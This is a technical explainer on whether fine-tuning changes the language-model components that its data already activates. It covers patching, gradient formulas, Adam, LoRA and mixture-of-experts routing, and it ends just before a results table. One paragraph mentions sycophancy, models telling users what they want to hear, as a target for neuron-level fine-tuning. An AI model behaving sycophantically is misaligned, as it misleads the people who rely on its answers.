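# Does fine-tuning change the parts of a language model that its training data already activates?

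## The question and the quantities it compares

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the network on a very large body of text. They then usually fine-tune it, which means changing the weights again in a shorter round of training so that the model, say, follows instructions or works better in a new domain. Before fine-tuning starts, some of the network's internal units already respond strongly to the new data, while many hardly respond at all. A natural guess is that fine-tuning will mostly change the units that respond. This is hard to check because researchers have measured several different quantities that are easy to confuse.

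### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP, or feed-forward layer). Each head gathers information from the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the current token's vector, while the MLP works on the current token alone. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), heads bring the features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one token's stream, and an MLP combines them into a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each token the model could produce next. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*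 (2025) explains, each part adds its output to the same stream, so a researcher can remove or swap one contribution and see how the logits change.

The MLP divides further into neurons. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write its output as a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i=\sum_i m_i v_i$$

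Here $x$ is the current token's vector, $k_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, $f$ is a simple non-linear function, and $v_i$ is the neuron's value vector. $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, which sets how much of the value vector is added to the stream for this token. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so it has 36,864 value vectors. Many newer models, including Llama, use a gated MLP, where each neuron has two sets of input weights and the model multiplies their results to get the activation. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) gives the formula.

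The weights $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the same for every input, while $m_i$ changes from token to token. Fine-tuning changes the weights, whereas activation is what the weights produce on particular data. The definitions therefore don't imply that the parts fine-tuning changes are the parts the data activates.

### Three ways to fine-tune

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the training data contain the desired outputs, and training raises the probability of each next token in them. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model generates outputs, a scoring rule or a second model gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Under RL, the model therefore generates part of the fine-tuning data. In both cases, an optimizer such as SGD or Adam uses the training signal to make many small weight updates.

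LoRA does either kind of training with fewer resources. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and the model runs with $W+BA$. Adding $BA$ generally changes every entry of $W$, so training few parameters can still change many neurons.

### Five quantities

Take one MLP neuron and a set of arithmetic problems as the fine-tuning data. A researcher could measure:

- Base activation: how strongly the neuron responds to the problems before any fine-tuning, for example the average of $|m_i|$ over all tokens. Geva and colleagues multiply by the length of the value vector when they rank neurons, since a weak activation on a long vector can add as much as a strong one on a short vector.
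- Causal importance in the base model: how much the base model's answers change when someone removes or replaces the neuron's activation.
- Weight change: the neuron's fine-tuned weights minus its base weights, or the size of that difference.
- Contribution to the new performance: how much of the improvement at arithmetic comes from this neuron's weight change.
- Causal importance after fine-tuning: the same removal test, run on the fine-tuned model.

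The question is whether a high $A_i$ predicts a high $D_i$, where $A_i$ is the average activation of component $i$ on the fine-tuning data in the base model, and $D_i=\lVert\theta_i^{\text{tuned}}-\theta_i^{\text{base}}\rVert$ is the size of its weight change.

Few studies compute exactly these two quantities, partly because developers often release base and fine-tuned weights without the fine-tuning data. Another reason is that both quantities are crude. A neuron that fires on all English text will also fire on arithmetic word problems, whether or not it helps to solve them, so researchers tend to prefer measuring causal importance. A large weight change may do nothing useful, so they look for the changes that produce the new skill. These substitutions are sensible, but they provide only indirect evidence about the original question.

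### Patching and ablation

Researchers measure a component's causal importance by intervening on a running model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the main method, activation patching, with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves one component's activation, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites that component's activation with the saved one. If the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Ablation is less targeted because it overwrites the activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, which disturbs everything the component does.

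What a patch tests depends on its direction. Putting a correct activation into a failing run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a wrong activation into a working run tests whether the right one was necessary. If the answer needs two heads, restoring only one achieves nothing, but breaking either one ruins the answer. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one fixes the answer and breaking one does no harm. Real models contain such redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when a researcher knocks out the usual one, and cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. A component can therefore matter a good deal and still get a low score. The scores also depend on the experimenter's choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different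 metrics and different ways of corrupting the prompt can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

Attribution patching, a fast approximation, shows how causal importance relates to activation. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, write the effect of replacing an activation as roughly

$$\Delta E \approx (a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

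where $f$ is the output being measured, such as a logit. The first factor is a difference in activation between two prompts, and the second is how sensitive the output is to that activation. A very active neuron scores zero if its activation is the same on both prompts, or if the output is insensitive to it.

### How the quantities come apart

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how much a weight changes during fine-tuning from how much it contributes to the new skill. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on 13 language tasks, then searched for a tiny set of weights whose fine-tuned values would reproduce the skill when copied into the base model. Copying at most 0.01% of the weights recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned performance. Sets that small did much worse when they consisted of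 the weights that had changed most. Panigrahi and colleagues also doubt that activations can show where a skill is located, because an activation depends on the input and on many other weights.

Causal importance in the base model is also an unreliable guide to where a change will work. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew and used a form of patching to estimate how much each layer contributed to recalling each fact. They then edited one MLP layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. At layer 6, the editing method's default, importance and success had a slight negative correlation (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the importance scores raised that to 94.8%. The experiment measured where imposed edits succeed, so it does not show where ordinary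 training would have changed the weights.

The important components can also stay the same while weights change elsewhere. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on prompts that contradict a fact the model has stored. Largely the same attention heads determined whether the model followed the prompt or the stored fact before and after tuning, and these heads were mostly in the upper half of the network. Earlier work that the paper cites places the changes from instruction tuning in the lower and middle layers. Both findings can be true because a changed lower layer alters the vector that a late head receives, so the head behaves differently even though its own weights have barely changed. The paper did not measure weight changes, so this explanation is plausible but has not been shown.

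### Overlap against chance

Many studies compare two quantities by listing the top-ranked components for each and counting how many appear in both lists, but the count means little unless it is compared with the overlap expected by chance. If a model has 100,000 components, the top 1% by activity and the top 1% by change are lists of 1,000 each. Two random lists of that size would share about 10 components, because each member of the first has a 1% chance of being in the second. If the real lists share 50, the overlap is five times chance and about thirteen standard deviations above it, which is too far to put down to luck. Even so, someone who trained only the 1,000 most active components would leave out 950, or 95%, of the ones that change most.

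In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a mathematics model with a general model from the same Qwen2.5 family. They ranked channels, the individual outputs of weight matrices, by how differently the two models activated on the same text, and then by how much the weights differed. The top 1% of each ranking held 17,505 channels. For English mathematics, the two lists shared 816 channels, or 4.7%, and across four kinds of text the overlap ranged from 3.8% to 5.6%. That is well above the 1% expected by chance but very far from a match. The activation score is only a stand-in for a base model's response, because it measures the difference between two trained models.

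Some papers instead use the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either list. Fifty shared components in two lists of 1,000 give 50/1,950, or 2.6%, so a Jaccard figure is not comparable with a plain percentage. Pandere and colleagues report an index of 0.67 to 0.82 for the top ten heads before and after tuning, which means that eight or nine of the ten are shared. The index also depends on the length of the list. On their longer, more persuasive prompts, when the list grew from ten heads to twenty, the index fell from 1.00 to 0.82 for Qwen and rose from 0.67 to 0.90 for Gemma.

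### The unit and the scale

Papers in this literature use "neuron" for different units. Chen and colleagues use it for a single weight, and *NeuroAda* (2025) uses it for a row of a weight matrix. The choice of unit can change the result. Jin and colleagues found that large activation differences were concentrated in a small fraction of channels, while the layers all looked much alike. Ranking whole layers would have shown almost no concentration in the same data. A single weight has no activation of its own, so a researcher has to use the activation of its input or output unit.

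Pooling neurons from different layers can produce a misleading correlation. If late layers have both larger activations and larger weight changes, the two will correlate across the whole model even when they are unrelated within every layer. Comparing neurons only with others in their own layer removes this effect.

Whether a change counts as large depends on how it is measured. Suppose one neuron's weights have length 10 and move by 0.2, while another's have length 1 and move by 0.1. The first neuron changed more in absolute terms, but the second changed five times as much relative to its size (10% against 2%). Adding up the changes within each component also favours big components, because they contain more weights.

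A measure of total change across a model can hide where the changes occurred. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) compares two fine-tuned 120-billion-parameter models whose weights changed by similar relative amounts, around $3\times10^{-5}$, but whose benchmark gains differed. In the version stored in the 16-bit format BF16, 43% of the change was in the shared experts, MLP blocks that process every token. In the version that stored those blocks in 4 bits, they did not change. The paper attributes the smaller gains to where the format allowed weights to change. The results are consistent with this explanation, but a comparison of two models cannot rule out other causes. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) found that activation patterns and weights both changed little overall, but these totals don't show whether the few large changes in each occurred in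 the same places.

### Why the answer matters

If base activation predicted weight change, one pass of the training data through the base model would show roughly which parts fine-tuning would change. Developers could train only those parts, or check in advance which existing abilities depend on them. Some already choose what to train using other measures of relevance. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes training only the neurons most associated with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and freezing the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues call the general approach "locating-then-tuning". The answer also matters for mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey that field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, asking whether it makes models safer. Much of the field's work would be more useful if findings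 about a base model still held after fine-tuning, and Pandere and colleagues expect monitoring and control tools built on base models to carry over.

The main reason for doubt, given by Chen and colleagues, is that a base model that cannot yet do a task has no mechanism for it. Researchers who analyse the model before training may therefore choose the wrong weights to update and freeze the ones needed for learning. When Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic and updated only a fifth of its weights, accuracy was 55.8% with weights chosen by causal importance in the base model and 43.8% with weights chosen at random. On logical reasoning, the random choice did slightly better, at 88.3% against 87.5%. The tasks had one-token answers and the weights were chosen by causal importance rather than activation, so the result is more a general warning about analysing the base model than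 a test of whether fine-tuning changes the parts its training data already activates.

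## What gradients and optimizers imply about where weights move

Backpropagation computes a weight's gradient, which is how fast the loss (the error score that training lowers) rises as the weight increases. The optimizer then turns the gradient into a change in the weight. A component's activation in the base model is a factor in the gradient, so we have good theoretical reason to expect active components to change most under plain SGD. But developers nearly always fine-tune language models with Adam or a variant of it, and Adam divides out most of activation's effect on the size of the change.

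### The gradient of a linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, so output $j$ is $z_j=\sum_k W_{jk}x_k$. If the weight $W_{jk}$ rises by a small amount $h$, output $j$ rises by $h\,x_k$ and no other output changes. The loss then changes by $\delta_j x_k h$, where $\delta_j$, the error at output $j$, is the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_j$. The gradient of the weight is therefore $\delta_j x_k$, the error at its output times the activation at its input.

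The layer uses the same weights for every token, so the contributions of all tokens add up:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\sum_t \delta_t\,x_t^{\top}$$

The vector $\delta_t$ is the error signal for token $t$. At the model's output, it is the difference between the prediction and the correct answer, and backpropagation carries it back through the layers. Attention heads are also built from linear layers, so the rule covers their weights.

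Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, used this sum to study how a model stores a single new fact. Each token contributes one input vector, which is its activation from the forward pass, and one error vector. The gradient from a prompt of $n$ tokens therefore has rank at most $n$, though it can affect millions of weights. In GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, the rank was exactly $n$ more than 98.5% of the time in every layer but the last.

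### One neuron in an MLP

An MLP's output is, as before, $\sum_i m_i v_i$ with $m_i=f(x\cdot k_i)$. Let $e_t$ be the error at that output for token $t$. The rule above gives the gradient of the neuron's value vector, and one more application of the chain rule gives the gradient of its input weights:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}=\sum_t m_{i,t}\,e_t \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k_i}=\sum_t (e_t\cdot v_i)\,f'(x_t\cdot k_i)\,x_t$$

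At any one token, all the neurons in a layer share the same error $e_t$, so the sizes of their value-vector gradients are exactly proportional to the sizes of their activations. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that fine-tuning changes what its data activates. The support weakens with several tokens, because the errors have directions and can cancel. For example, if a neuron has activation 2 on each of two tokens whose errors are equal and opposite, its value vector gets zero gradient even though its average activation is high.

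The gradient of a neuron's input weights contains the slope $f'$ of the activation function instead of the activation itself. Under ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the slope is 1 for any positive input, so a neuron that barely fires can receive as large an input-weight gradient as one that fires strongly. The gradient depends more on $e_t\cdot v_i$, which measures whether the neuron's value vector points along the error.

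Katz and colleagues call the joint effect "imprint and shift". The update to the first MLP matrix adds or subtracts copies of the layer's input, so that the same input will activate the neurons differently next time. The update to the second matrix shifts the value vectors towards the token that the model should have produced. They tested the second half by editing GPT2-xl without backpropagation. For 1,000 facts, they multiplied one layer's activations at the last token of the prompt by the embedding of the desired answer, and added the result to the layer's value vectors. Each value vector thus moved in proportion to its neuron's activation. Katz and colleagues report that this matched established editing methods at changing the answer to the prompt itself, but fell short of one of them, ROME, on paraphrases and on leaving other facts alone. Such updates are evidently enough to insert an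 answer, but this result does not establish whether ordinary fine-tuning over thousands of examples produces the same pattern.

### Silent neurons

If a ReLU neuron's input $x\cdot k_i$ is negative on every token of the fine-tuning data, its activation and slope are always zero, so neither its input weights nor its value vector receives any gradient, however large the errors are. They can start to receive gradient only if updates to lower layers change $x$ enough to make $x\cdot k_i$ positive on some token.

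Some models have many such neurons. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, all of them early, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and diverse body of text. Far more neurons are inactive on a single input than on every input. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports that each input activates very few ReLU neurons, but different inputs activate different ones, so a whole dataset can activate nearly all of them. Inactive neurons can also become active during training. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) found that some layers gained active neurons during training while others lost them, although about 5% of a layer's neurons were inactive at the start and never became active.

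Most current models use a smooth alternative to ReLU, commonly GELU or SiLU, so their neurons rarely output exactly zero. Where ReLU returns zero, these functions return small negative values. At an input of −3, GELU returns about −0.004 with a slope of −0.012, and SiLU returns about −0.14 with a slope of −0.09. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter architecture with each of the three functions. The models performed about equally well, but ReLU set far more activations to zero.

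Gated neurons have another way to keep learning while nearly inactive. Their activation is a product, $m_i=g(x\cdot k_i)\,(x\cdot u_i)$, where $u_i$ is the second set of input weights and $g$ is usually SiLU. If $x\cdot u_i$ is zero, the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream and its value vector gets no gradient, but $u_i$ still gets a gradient of $(e\cdot v_i)\,g(x\cdot k_i)\,x$.

Many of these activations are negligible in practice. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) found that LLaMA-2, whose neurons are gated, could do without roughly the smallest 70% of its neuron outputs before performance suffered noticeably. A negligible activation gives a negligible value-vector gradient. The difference between zero and nearly zero therefore hardly matters under SGD, though it matters a great deal under Adam.

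### The error factor

Text that the model already predicts well produces only small gradients, even for a strongly active neuron, because the neuron's activation is multiplied by a small error. Suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$. The error at that token's logit is $p-1$, and the error at each other logit is the probability the model gave the corresponding token. *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on training models from preferences, notes that the absolute values of these errors sum to $2(1-p)$. The sum is 0.02 when the model gives the correct token a 99% chance and 1.8, or 90 times as large, when it gives that token a 10% chance.

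A ninetyfold difference in error can easily reverse a ranking by activation. As a rough illustration, say one neuron fires at 2.0 on well-predicted tokens and another fires at 0.1 on badly predicted tokens. If the error reaching each neuron were proportional to the error at the output, the products of activation and error would be 0.04 and 0.18. The second neuron would get more than four times the gradient, despite being one-twentieth as active.

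In a real network, the error passes through many layers before it reaches a given weight, so the size of the gradient at the logits doesn't alone determine its size at the weights. *ProFit* (2026) proves that in SFT the size of the gradient over all parameters is at least a constant times $1-p$, provided that the parameters can move every logit independently. For RL, *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) measured the gradient over all parameters for individual tokens and found its size roughly proportional to $1-p$. For distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities, *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calculated the size of each token's gradient at the logits in a snapshot of 1.18 million tokens. Tokens to which the student gave low probability accounted for a disproportionate share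 of the total. These results concern the overall size of a token's gradient and don't show which neurons receive it.

RL adds another way for the error to vanish. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes GRPO, a widely used RL method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers earn the same reward, the prompt contributes no gradient. A neuron could therefore be very active on a set of easy problems and receive no gradient from them, because the model solves them every time.

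Error signals also differ in size between positions in the same text. When Katz and colleagues edited facts in GPT2-xl, most prompt tokens had error signals close to zero. The large ones were at the words naming the subject, in the early layers, and at the last token, about a quarter to halfway up the network. This is partly because their loss covered only the final answer. SFT usually computes a loss on every response token, which would spread the error more widely. In either case, averaging the base model's activations over all tokens gives equal weight to many positions that contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

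A better predictor under SGD would therefore multiply each activation by the error that accompanies it. This product is the gradient at the start of training, and computing it takes a backward pass as well as a forward pass. Base activation takes less compute to measure and doesn't require the correct outputs, but only because it leaves out the error.

### Components that are active on everything

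Some components respond to nearly all text, so they receive gradient from any task. If a neuron has the same activation $c$ on every token, its value vector's gradient is $c\sum_t e_t$, where $e_t$ is the error at token $t$. The value vector then acts like a bias term, which the layer adds regardless of content. The sum is large when the errors share a direction, as they might if every answer in the data uses an unfamiliar format, but much of it cancels when different tokens need different corrections.

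The effect of exposure is easiest to see in a model's input embedding table. Each token has its own row, which receives a gradient only when that token appears. *TIDE* (2026) compared a common token with one about a million times rarer and estimated that the common token's row accumulates about five orders of magnitude more squared gradient over a training run. The ratio depends on assumptions about the size of each gradient, but most of it comes from frequency. The same reasoning applies to an MLP neuron, though whether it receives a gradient doesn't depend so simply on one token.

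High activation can thus predict that a component will change even when the component isn't specific to the task. Comparing its activation on the fine-tuning data with its activation on ordinary text would distinguish task-specific components from those that are highly active on text in general.

An early toy-model experiment tried to trace weight changes back to the text that caused them. The experimenters trained three-layer language models from scratch on Wikipedia text, using SGD, and recorded how each training example changed each weight. They kept the 1,000 largest changes at every step and looked for words that were unusually common in the examples behind them. The method picked out 46 neurons, of which 23 had some connection to particular words, and all of those were in the last layer. One neuron's weights changed sharply on text containing "war". Switching that neuron off changed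 the model's prediction in 56% of the cases where the model predicted "war" either before or after it was switched off.

That neuron's activations on "war" looked much like those of its neighbours, and it was not among the ten most active or ten least active neurons listed for its layer. The error factor allows activation and weight change to differ, so the example is suggestive. But the models started from random weights, so there was no pretrained model whose response to new data could be measured. The experimenters also chose their examples from the neurons where the method worked, and in the earlier layers it mostly failed. The work is more useful as a demonstration that researchers can record training at this level of detail, at least in a tiny model, where storing every change took 882 GB.

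### Two neurons under SGD and Adam

When the errors are identical, a strongly active neuron gets a larger gradient than a weakly active one, but the choice of optimizer can remove this advantage. For example, if two neurons have activations of 2.0 and 0.02 on a single token, and the error for one entry of each neuron's value vector is 0.1, the gradients for those entries are 0.2 and 0.002.

| | Strongly active neuron | Weakly active neuron |
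|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Gradient (activation × error of 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| SGD step at learning rate 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| Adam's first step at learning rate 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

SGD multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so the active neuron moves a hundred times as far. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every weight: one of its gradient, $\bar g$, and one of its squared gradient, $\overline{g^2}$. The step is

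$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, by default $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. On the first step, after a correction for the averages having started at zero, $\bar g$ is just the gradient and $\sqrt{\overline{g^2}}$ is its absolute value. The ratio is +1 or −1, and both weights move by the learning rate.

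The same cancellation continues after the first step. If every gradient a weight receives is a hundred times smaller, the numerator and denominator of Adam's update both shrink a hundredfold and the step stays the same. So if two neurons fire on the same tokens, but one always fires at a hundredth of the other's strength, Adam moves their value vectors by almost exactly the same amount.

Adam stops normalizing the step size only when gradients are so small that $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator. In Miahi and Belilovsky's example, a gradient of $10^{-12}$ at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ gives a step of about $3\times10^{-10}$, a ten-thousandth of the usual size. A weight whose gradient is exactly zero on every step doesn't move at all, so Adam preserves the difference between silent and active neurons but removes most of the difference between weakly and strongly active ones. Because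 GELU and gated neurons are rarely exactly silent, nearly every weight in a model that uses them can move. Miahi and Belilovsky measured non-zero gradients for about 99% of weights at each step of RL fine-tuning, although BF16 rounding prevents most of the resulting changes from affecting the next forward pass.

The simplest prediction for Adam is that every neuron's weights change by roughly the same absolute amount. If so, the neurons with the largest relative change would mostly be those whose weights were small to begin with.

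### Many steps: direction counts for more than size

Over many steps, Adam moves weights by different amounts, because some gradients keep their sign and others don't. If a gradient alternates between +0.2 and −0.2, its running average stays near zero while the running average of its square stays near 0.04, so the weight hardly moves. If the gradient is always +0.002, Adam moves the weight a full step each time.

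Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, make this exact for the case where Adam averages the gradient and its square over the same period. The size of the step is then

$$|\Delta w|=\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\bar g^{\,2}}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is a running estimate of the gradient's variance. The step approaches the full learning rate when the gradient is steady and shrinks when noise dominates.

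Which of two weights moves farther can depend on the optimizer. Suppose one weight's gradient has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another's has a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.0002. Under SGD, the first weight drifts ten times as far as the second. Under Adam, the first weight's net movement per step is about a tenth of the learning rate, because its gradient's standard deviation is ten times its mean, while the second weight moves by nearly the full learning rate. Over 1,000 Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, the first weight drifts about 0.001 and the second about 0.01.

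Adam is often described as following the sign of the gradient and ignoring its size. *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023) points out that Adam does exactly this, becoming "sign descent", when its averaging of squared gradients is turned off and its $\epsilon$ is set to zero. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) also concludes that sign descent is a better model of Adam than natural gradient descent, which rescales steps by how much they change the model's predictions. According to *DP-AdamBC* (2023), however, Adam takes constant-size steps where the gradient's variance is low but shrinks them towards zero where the sign is uncertain.

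Adam's steps roughly follow the sign of the averaged gradient, but this description is incomplete. Orvieto and Gower trained more than 1,300 language models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and compared Adam with several simpler update rules. Taking the sign of the averaged gradient closed 96% of the gap in prediction quality between SGD and Adam, but needed about a third more training to match Adam. The experiments measured how well models predicted text during pretraining, so they support this description of Adam's steps but don't directly show which neurons fine-tuning changes.

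How often a neuron fires still matters under Adam, though less than under SGD. Suppose a weight receives the same gradient $g$ on a fraction $p$ of training steps and zero on the rest. Its average gradient is $pg$ and its average squared gradient is $pg^2$, so its average step is about

$$\eta\,\frac{pg}{\sqrt{pg^2}}=\eta\sqrt{p}$$

Under Adam, the weights of a neuron that fires in one batch out of a hundred move a tenth as far as those of a neuron that fires in every batch, compared with a hundredth as far under SGD. The figure for Adam assumes that its running average of squared gradients covers many batches. A batch can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so few neurons would go a whole batch without firing.

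When a neuron fires after a long silence, its weights can move unusually far, depending on the optimizer's settings. With the default settings in Kingma and Ba, a weight whose gradient has been zero until now moves about 3.2 times the learning rate, because the average of squared gradients responds more slowly than the average gradient. With the shorter averaging window for squared gradients that many language-model developers prefer, the same weight moves less than half the learning rate.

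Base activation could still predict weight change under Adam if active neurons also received more consistent gradients. That's plausible for a neuron that responds to one kind of context, since the model may make the same mistake each time that context appears, but less plausible for a neuron that fires on everything and receives conflicting gradients. We can't tell from theory which pattern is more common in a real model. Miahi and Belilovsky expect the ratio of averages in Adam's formula to stay near 1 in RL fine-tuning, but they had not measured it during training. If the ratio were near 1 for nearly all weights, activation could predict little about which weights change more.

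### What weight decay adds

Developers often combine Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the usual version, called AdamW, the optimizer subtracts $\eta\lambda w$ from each weight $w$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant. This amount doesn't depend on the data, so weight decay shrinks the weights of silent neurons as well as active ones.

With $\lambda=0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight of 0.02 shrinks by $2\times10^{-8}$ per step, which is 500 times smaller than a full Adam step. Over 1,000 steps, decay alone shrinks every weight by 0.1%. This is a minor correction for a neuron that received gradients throughout, but it is the entire change for a neuron that received none. A study that counts every weight that differs from its base value would count the second neuron as changed. Such changes are easy to recognise in high precision because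 all of the neuron's weights shrink by the same proportion. Some fine-tuning runs, including those that Miahi and Belilovsky used to study update sparsity, set weight decay to zero.

### LoRA spreads the update across neurons

LoRA breaks the link between a neuron's own activation and its own weight change even under SGD. Consider the second MLP matrix, whose columns are the value vectors, and let $m$ be the vector of all the neurons' activations on one token. In the product $BA$ that LoRA adds to this matrix, $A$ usually starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero, so the first gradient goes entirely to $B$. After one SGD step, the change in neuron $i$'s value vector is

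$$\Delta v_i=-\eta\,e\,\sum_j m_j\,(a_j\cdot a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the column of $A$ that belongs to neuron $i$. Ordinary SGD would give $-\eta\,e\,m_i$. LoRA replaces the neuron's own activation with a weighted mixture of every neuron's activation, and the weights come from the random matrix $A$.

In the two-neuron example, if the rank is 1 and both entries of $A$ are 1, each neuron has an effective activation of 2.0 + 0.02 = 2.02. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an error of 0.1, both value-vector entries move by 0.00202, whereas full SGD would move one of them 100 times as far as the other.

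A higher rank reduces the mixing, but in a wide layer the other neurons' contribution still dominates. With 10,000 neurons that each have an activation of about 0.1, a rank of 16, and the columns of $A$ scaled to length 1, that contribution typically has a size of about 2.5, or 25 times a neuron's own activation. Only a neuron with an activation well above 2.5 would clearly stand out. Later steps also train $A$, which changes the mixture but doesn't remove it.

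The input weights behave differently because LoRA's $B$ for the first MLP matrix has a separate row for each neuron, and that row's gradient contains the slope of the neuron's activation function. A ReLU neuron that stays silent has zero slope, so its row stays at zero and its input weights don't change. Its value vector can still change, but this has no effect on the model's output while the neuron stays silent. A study of LoRA-tuned models that measures only the size of weight changes would still count that change.

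### Experts that receive no tokens

Mixture-of-experts models are the clearest case of a component that can't be trained because it isn't active. Such a model replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *A Provably Effective Method for Pruning Experts in Fine-tuned Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes the usual rule, in which the router scores all the experts for a token, gives the top few a positive weight, and gives the rest a weight of exactly zero. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight. If no token in the fine-tuning data reaches an expert, its output is always multiplied by zero, so it gets no gradient from the task loss. This holds even for experts with GELU or gated neurons, because the zero weight applies to the whole expert.

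Unused experts seem to be rare. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) recorded the routing of 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and 500,000 tokens of code in a 35-billion-parameter model. No layer had more than one expert that received no tokens, and the typical layer had none. Usage was still uneven and depended heavily on the kind of text. The 64 busiest experts in a layer for Wikipedia and the 64 busiest for code overlapped by 16.4%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Fine-tuning on code would therefore send most of its gradient to different experts than fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles would.

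*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) argues that experts that receive only a few tokens get fewer effective updates, in proportion to their probability of being chosen, and that these updates are also smaller. It calls this gradient starvation and proposes adding experts that are always active, which had consistently larger gradients than the routed ones. Always-active experts receive gradients from every domain in the data, much like the neurons that fire on all text.

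In mixture-of-experts models, too, larger gradients do not guarantee larger weight changes. In a batch of many thousands of tokens, even a rarely used expert will usually receive a few, so its gradient is small but not zero, and Adam scales it up. But a gradient from a few tokens is noisier than one from thousands, which makes the net weight change under Adam smaller. Routing frequency should therefore predict weight change better than the size of a neuron's activation does, but less strongly than the gradients alone suggest.

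## Skill neurons found while the weights are frozen

In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) looked for neurons in a pretrained model that were already suited to a given task, without changing any of the model's weights. We can't identify such neurons from gradient formulas alone, which describe how a neuron's weights will move once its activations and errors are known. The team studied RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words, on seven English classification tasks: three on sentiment, two on the relation between a pair of texts, and two on topic.

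### Scoring a neuron by how well it separates the labels

The method relies on prompt tuning. Wang and colleagues put 127 extra vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of every input. These vectors take the place of word embeddings but don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts only the soft prompt, so that the model fills a blank with the right label word, such as "Positive" or "Negative". They then scored each neuron as follows:

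1. Run the training examples through the model with the tuned prompt, and record the neuron's average activation at one prompt position. This is its baseline.
2. On separate examples, count an activation above the baseline as a guess of "positive" and anything else as "negative", and compute how often the guess is right.
3. If the accuracy is below 50%, flip the guesses. A neuron that is reliably low on positive reviews is as informative as one that is reliably high.
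4. Do this for every prompt position and keep the best result.
5. Repeat with five separately trained prompts and take the average.

The result is the neuron's predictivity, and the neurons with the highest predictivity are the skill neurons. Wang and colleagues split each three-label task into two yes-or-no questions and used the best neuron for each question as input to a simple classifier.

Predictivity is different from base activation. A neuron that activates at 0.2 on positive reviews and 0.1 on negative ones can score 100%, while a neuron that activates at 5 on every review scores about 50%.

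The accuracies that Wang and colleagues report, in percent, are:

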